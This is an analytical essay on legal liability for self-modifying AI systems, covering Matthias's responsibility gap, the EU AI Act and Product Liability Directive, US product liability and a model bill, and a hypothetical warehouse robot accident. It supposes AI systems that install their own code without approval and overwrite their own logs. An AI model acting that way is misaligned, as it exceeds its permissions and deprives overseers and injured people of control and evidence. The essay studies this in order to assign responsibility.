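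Matthias argues that there will be more and more cases where holding any person responsible would be unjust. In one of his examples, an elevator system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer can point out that the system had changed its own settings since delivery. Matthias also discusses software that evolves its own code, and describes its designer as creating "a machine that programs itself".

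The argument fits some self-modifications better than others. Matthias contrasts programs whose rules people can read and correct with neural networks, whose knowledge people can only infer from behavior. An engineer can read a change to harness code before it runs, even if an AI system wrote it, but can't read an update to a model's weights.

### Choosing to deploy, approve or give up control

One reply to Matthias is that people are responsible for deciding to use a machine they can't predict. If you let an untrained dog loose in a playground, you can't know which child it will bite, but you are still responsible for the bite. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without proper warnings. He calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell.

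The reply works better for compensation than for blame. Suppose two hospitals adopt the same system after the same careful tests, and a patient dies at one of them. Both took the same risk, so it is hard to see why one deserves more blame than the other. If the risk was worth taking, perhaps neither deserves any. But it still seems fair for the hospital or the manufacturer to compensate the family. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, and the gap looks much smaller once the two are separated.

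Unlike the elevator's continual adjustments to its settings, a proposed code change can wait until a named person accepts it. An engineer who reads the change and the test results, and is free to refuse, has the kind of control that Matthias requires. An engineer who must approve 300 changes a day does not have that control, and it would be unjust to blame only that engineer for a bad change. The managers who chose to set that workload are responsible for it.

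A third reply is that when designers gradually transfer control to the machine, as Matthias describes, the transfer is their own act. A company that could have kept a veto over changes can't excuse itself by saying it no longer had one. Nobody could approve every movement of an elevator, but a company can hold a software change for a day while somebody checks it. Society may also need AI systems that write code, but that doesn't mean it needs any that install their own code unchecked.

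These replies don't resolve cases where everyone took proper care and a change still caused harm. Matthias notes that when an ordinary accident is nobody's fault, society shares the cost, for example through taxes and insurance. But he argues that traditional ways of assigning responsibility can't close the gap for learning machines. Product liability law makes the manufacturer pay, whether or not it was at fault.

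### When does a modifier become the provider?

The EU's AI Act makes the "provider" of a high-risk AI system responsible for its compliance. Another company can become the provider by substantially modifying the system. CERRE explains that Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the original provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which it was assessed.

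Article 25(1) lists three ways to become the provider:

- put your own name or trademark on a high-risk system
- substantially modify a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards
- change the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk

The initial provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, though it may still have a duty to cooperate.

CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys software for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, and adds a feature that analyzes videos of the candidates, it has probably made a substantial modification. It is less clear whether the retailer has done so if it only retrains the software on the past year's applications or lowers the cut-off score in the vendor's settings. A self-modifying system could make any of these changes itself, and someone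 would have to notice a change before anyone could classify it.

A change to one system can also make another less safe. In a second CERRE example, a hospital uses software from one company to score patients' risk before surgery. Software from another company uses those scores to set the sensitivity of its post-surgery alarms. The first company recalibrates its scores under a plan approved in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. The alarms may then become less reliable even though nobody has changed their software. Neither company is clearly responsible for the combined result.

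CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of minor updates adds up to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to companies' compliance work. The case for such checks is much stronger when a system modifies itself hundreds of times a month.

### The compute threshold for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models that many products share. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 cover companies that modify somebody else's model. According to CERRE, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

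The Commission's rough test for this is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original:

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

If the original training took $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, the modifier crosses the threshold at $10^{25}$. A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original figure instead uses a fixed threshold of about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations for models with systemic risk and $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ for others.

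Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its benchmark score without any training. A change like that could never reach the threshold. It might still count as a modification of an AI system under Article 25, but only if the system was high-risk or became so. Hacker and Holweg describe another risk that requires no training, in which a factory maintenance assistant endangers workers by consulting outdated manuals.

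Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the change creates or increases a risk. This would catch small but dangerous changes, but it would be less predictable than a compute threshold alone, because assessors can disagree about a risk more easily than about a number of operations.

The threshold doesn't matter when a developer's own model rewrites the code that trains its successor, because the developer is the provider of both models.

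### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

An injured person's right to compensation comes mainly from national law and from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985. The AI Act gives no such right. As first published, the directive covered products marketed after December 9, 2026, and the old rules covered those marketed before that date, so products marketed on December 9 fell under neither. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

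The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must adopt by December 9, 2026. Those laws generally may not be stricter or more lenient than the directive.

Under the directive, a manufacturer must pay for damage from its defective products even if it wasn't careless, so the visitor doesn't have to prove that anyone at the robot company could have predicted the accident. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product, including software that people use over the internet.

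A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. It loses this defense if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. A manufacturer has control in this sense if it makes or consents to a change, or if it can still supply updates.

Anyone else who substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer. They can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part the modification did not affect. When several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and no contract can take that right away.

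The directive's recitals, which guide courts in interpreting it, address learning systems. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product with the "ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for harm. Unpredictability does not excuse the manufacturer, because it chose to build an unpredictable product. This comes close to directly rejecting Matthias's argument, at least for compensation.

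Recital 40 covers substantial modifications that result from an AI system's continuous learning. The law treats the modified product as newly supplied when the change occurs, which restarts the ten-year period after which most claims expire. The same rule might also bring a robot sold in 2025 under the new directive if it changes substantially in 2027, though no court has decided this.

The directive covers only harm to individuals, who can claim for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work. If the file-deleting agent described earlier destroyed somebody's family photos, the owner could claim, unless a free backup existed. A company could not claim for lost business records. Matthias's executive could not claim either, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses.

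For those losses, people have to rely on contracts or national negligence law. The EU considered a separate AI liability directive but abandoned it in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025).

### When the defendant holds the evidence

The visitor would normally have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. This is difficult when the logs, test results and earlier versions of the software all belong to the defendant. Under the European Union's directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure. The order can require the company to compile a new document from its records. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends a hearing.

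If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume this if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. According to the recitals, this includes failing to log the product's operation where the law requires it.

If a case remains too difficult to prove even after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. A person injured by an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system works. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

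These rules give companies a good reason to keep the evidence file for each change. But they may not help a claimant if a system overwrote its own logs. The duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company could argue that it withheld nothing because the logs no longer existed. The claimant would then need to show that the law required those logs, or that the case was too complex to prove without them.

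### US law and a model bill

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Courts generally recognize three kinds of defect: a mistake in manufacturing, an unsafe design and a failure to warn. They have been less consistent about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed, as long as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas expressed in it.

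An injured person can also sue for negligence. Kierans and colleagues point out that following common practice is not always a defense. In a 1932 case, a tugboat lacked a working radio receiver, as did many others. The court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. A company that installed AI-drafted changes without independent review could not excuse itself by saying that its competitors did the same.

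The traditional US rule makes sellers strictly liable only if the product reaches the user without substantial change. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a molding machine, and a worker was injured. New York's highest court held that the maker was not liable for the machine's design, even if it could have foreseen the alteration. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), where somebody had removed the guard from a meat grinder, the same court held that a maker may still have to warn users about alterations it can foresee. Some other states are more willing to hold makers liable for foreseeable changes.

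The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would settle several of these questions. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published it in July 2026 as a model bill, which has no force unless a state enacts it. The bill would classify the most capable AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

Under the bill, a developer could avoid this role only by proving that somebody else had made a "substantial alteration" to the model. The alteration would have to change the model's capabilities, behavior or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and be the direct legal cause of the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count, and neither would any change the developer should have known its release would make possible.

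Companies that distribute or use the model could share liability if their conduct helped cause the harm. Developers could not use contracts to shift their own liability to customers, and developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If relevant records were missing, a court could infer that their contents would have counted against the developer. This rule deals with overwritten logs better than the EU directive does.

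The institute argues that developers are best placed to prevent harm, because only they know how they trained and tested their models. This is persuasive for a closed model. But when a model's weights are public, its developer can foresee almost any kind of retraining, so the exception might hardly ever apply. Some developers would probably stop publishing weights, and whether that would be good depends on how dangerous the models are.

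### What if the model drafted the change?

None of these rules allows an AI system to be held responsible. A "substantial alteration" in the Future of Life Institute's bill means a change by a person other than the developer, and a person must be an individual, a company or another legal entity. The bill explicitly says that AI models are not persons. If a model installs its own change, the developer therefore remains the manufacturer and cannot argue in its defense that the model acted autonomously.

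If a customer installs a change that the model drafted, the customer has modified the model and the exception could apply. But the developer would still have to prove that the change was unforeseeable, which would be difficult if it sold the model for writing code. The EU directive makes only people and organizations liable for modifications. This is sensible because a company could otherwise avoid liability by having a model write its riskiest code.

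The rules differ more on the liability of the company that supplied the drafting model. Suppose an outside company's model wrote the warehouse controller but plays no part in running the robots. Under the EU directive, a component must be integrated into the product or connected with it, so the model probably doesn't count as a component. The model bill would treat a harmful output as a product of the AI model, so the visitor might be able to sue the AI model's developer.

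### Three versions of the warehouse accident

Suppose the robots went on sale in the EU in 2027, and the new controller doesn't send the brakes the signal that it is still working. The controller crashes, the brakes don't engage, and the robot hits the visitor. Who is liable depends on how the new controller got onto the robot.

| Who installed it? | EU directive | Current US law |
|---|---|---|
| The maker, as an update | The maker | The maker, if the court treats the update as a product or part of one |
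| The warehouse company, against the maker's advice | Probably the warehouse company, and possibly the maker | The warehouse company if it was negligent, and less probably the maker |
| The system, with nobody's approval | Probably the maker, and possibly the warehouse company | Unsettled, but the maker is an obvious defendant |

The directive relies on the relevant product safety rules to define a substantial modification. For these robots, that means the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027. It roughly defines a substantial modification as an unplanned change that creates a hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. Losing the brake check would probably qualify.

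### The maker sends out the update

This is the simplest case. The maker controlled the update, so it can't argue that the defect arose after the sale, and it makes no difference that an AI system wrote the code. If a supplier's defective component contributed, the visitor can also claim against the supplier. The warehouse company might also be negligent, for example if it had seen the brakes fail and still let visitors in.

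According to the European Union's recitals, a manufacturer is not liable for harm caused by a missing security update if it supplied the update and the owner didn't install it. But it could still be liable for the original fault in the controller.

The main uncertainty for regulators is whether the update needed a new safety assessment. CERRE considers it unclear whether a vendor that replaces the underlying model of a high-risk system has made a substantial modification under the AI Act. The answer matters less to the visitor, because the robot was unsafe either way.

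### The warehouse company approves it against advice

The warehouse company made the change without the maker's consent, so it probably counts as the manufacturer of the modified robots. The company could object that the directive covers only modifiers who supply a product to others or "put it into service", which the European Union defines as the first use of a product that was not previously on the market. These robots had been on the market before the change. A court would probably reject the objection, because the recitals treat a substantially modified product as new and the definition of a manufacturer includes a company that makes a product for its own use.

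The visitor might try to hold the maker liable too. Under one part of the definition, a maker that can still send updates has "control", even if it opposed this change. Read literally, that would make such a maker liable for every change a customer makes. A better reading is that a change is outside the maker's control if the maker neither made it nor agreed to it.

The visitor could also argue that the robots were defective from the start, because they let a customer install a dangerous controller too easily. The maker's warning would not be a complete defense, since a warning alone can't make a defective product safe.

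The engineering firm that reviewed the controller is not a manufacturer, so the visitor could sue it only under other national rules, such as negligence. The warehouse company could sue the firm for breach of contract. If the maker is not a party to the case, the warehouse company can't use the directive to obtain the maker's design files and would have to rely on national rules about evidence from third parties.

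In New York, the maker could rely on *Robinson*, and having given a warning would help it answer a claim like the one in *Liriano*. The warehouse company doesn't sell robots, so the visitor would normally have to prove that the company was negligent. The company's decision to ignore a specific warning would be strong evidence of negligence.

If the robots ran on a frontier model and the warehouse company had altered the model itself, the developer could lose the model bill's exception for having warned against that alteration, because the warning would show that it foresaw the change. A developer might then be tempted not to warn, although that would expose it to a claim for failure to warn. A state that adopts the bill should make clear that a specific warning does not count against the developer in this way.

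### The system installs it without approval

The visitor's best argument here is that the maker sold a robot that could install new code without anyone's approval. That flaw existed from the start, so the maker can't claim the defect arose later, even if the maker can no longer send updates.

The maker could also argue, as a defense under the European Union's directive, that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the maker knew. Member states can remove this defense in some circumstances. The defense might succeed if the court describes the defect as the system leaving out the message to the brakes, since perhaps nobody could have predicted that. It would be weaker if the court describes the defect as the missing approval step, because engineers have long known that it is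 dangerous to install untested code in a machine. The missing approval step is the better description, because the maker could have done something about it.

The warehouse company may be responsible if it switched off an approval step the maker provided. A court would then have to decide whether the substantial modification occurred when the company switched off that step or when the system installed the controller months later. The case could depend on records of who changed the system's permissions.

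The AI Act is less clear about who is responsible if a high-risk system, such as hiring software, modifies itself. The change may require a new conformity assessment, but Article 25 transfers the provider's role only to a company that makes a modification. The original provider therefore probably keeps the role, even if it doesn't know about the change. CERRE also considers Article 25 poorly suited to AI agents that begin doing high-risk work without anyone deciding they should. It asks regulators to clarify whether the agent's provider or its operator should be responsible.

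US courts developed their rule on substantial change for cases where people altered machines. They could treat a controller that the robot installed in itself as a later alteration, which would help the maker, or as the result of the robot working as designed, which would help the visitor.

Even a clear rule does little to help the visitor if the liable company is insolvent. The EU directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for such cases, but doesn't require them to.
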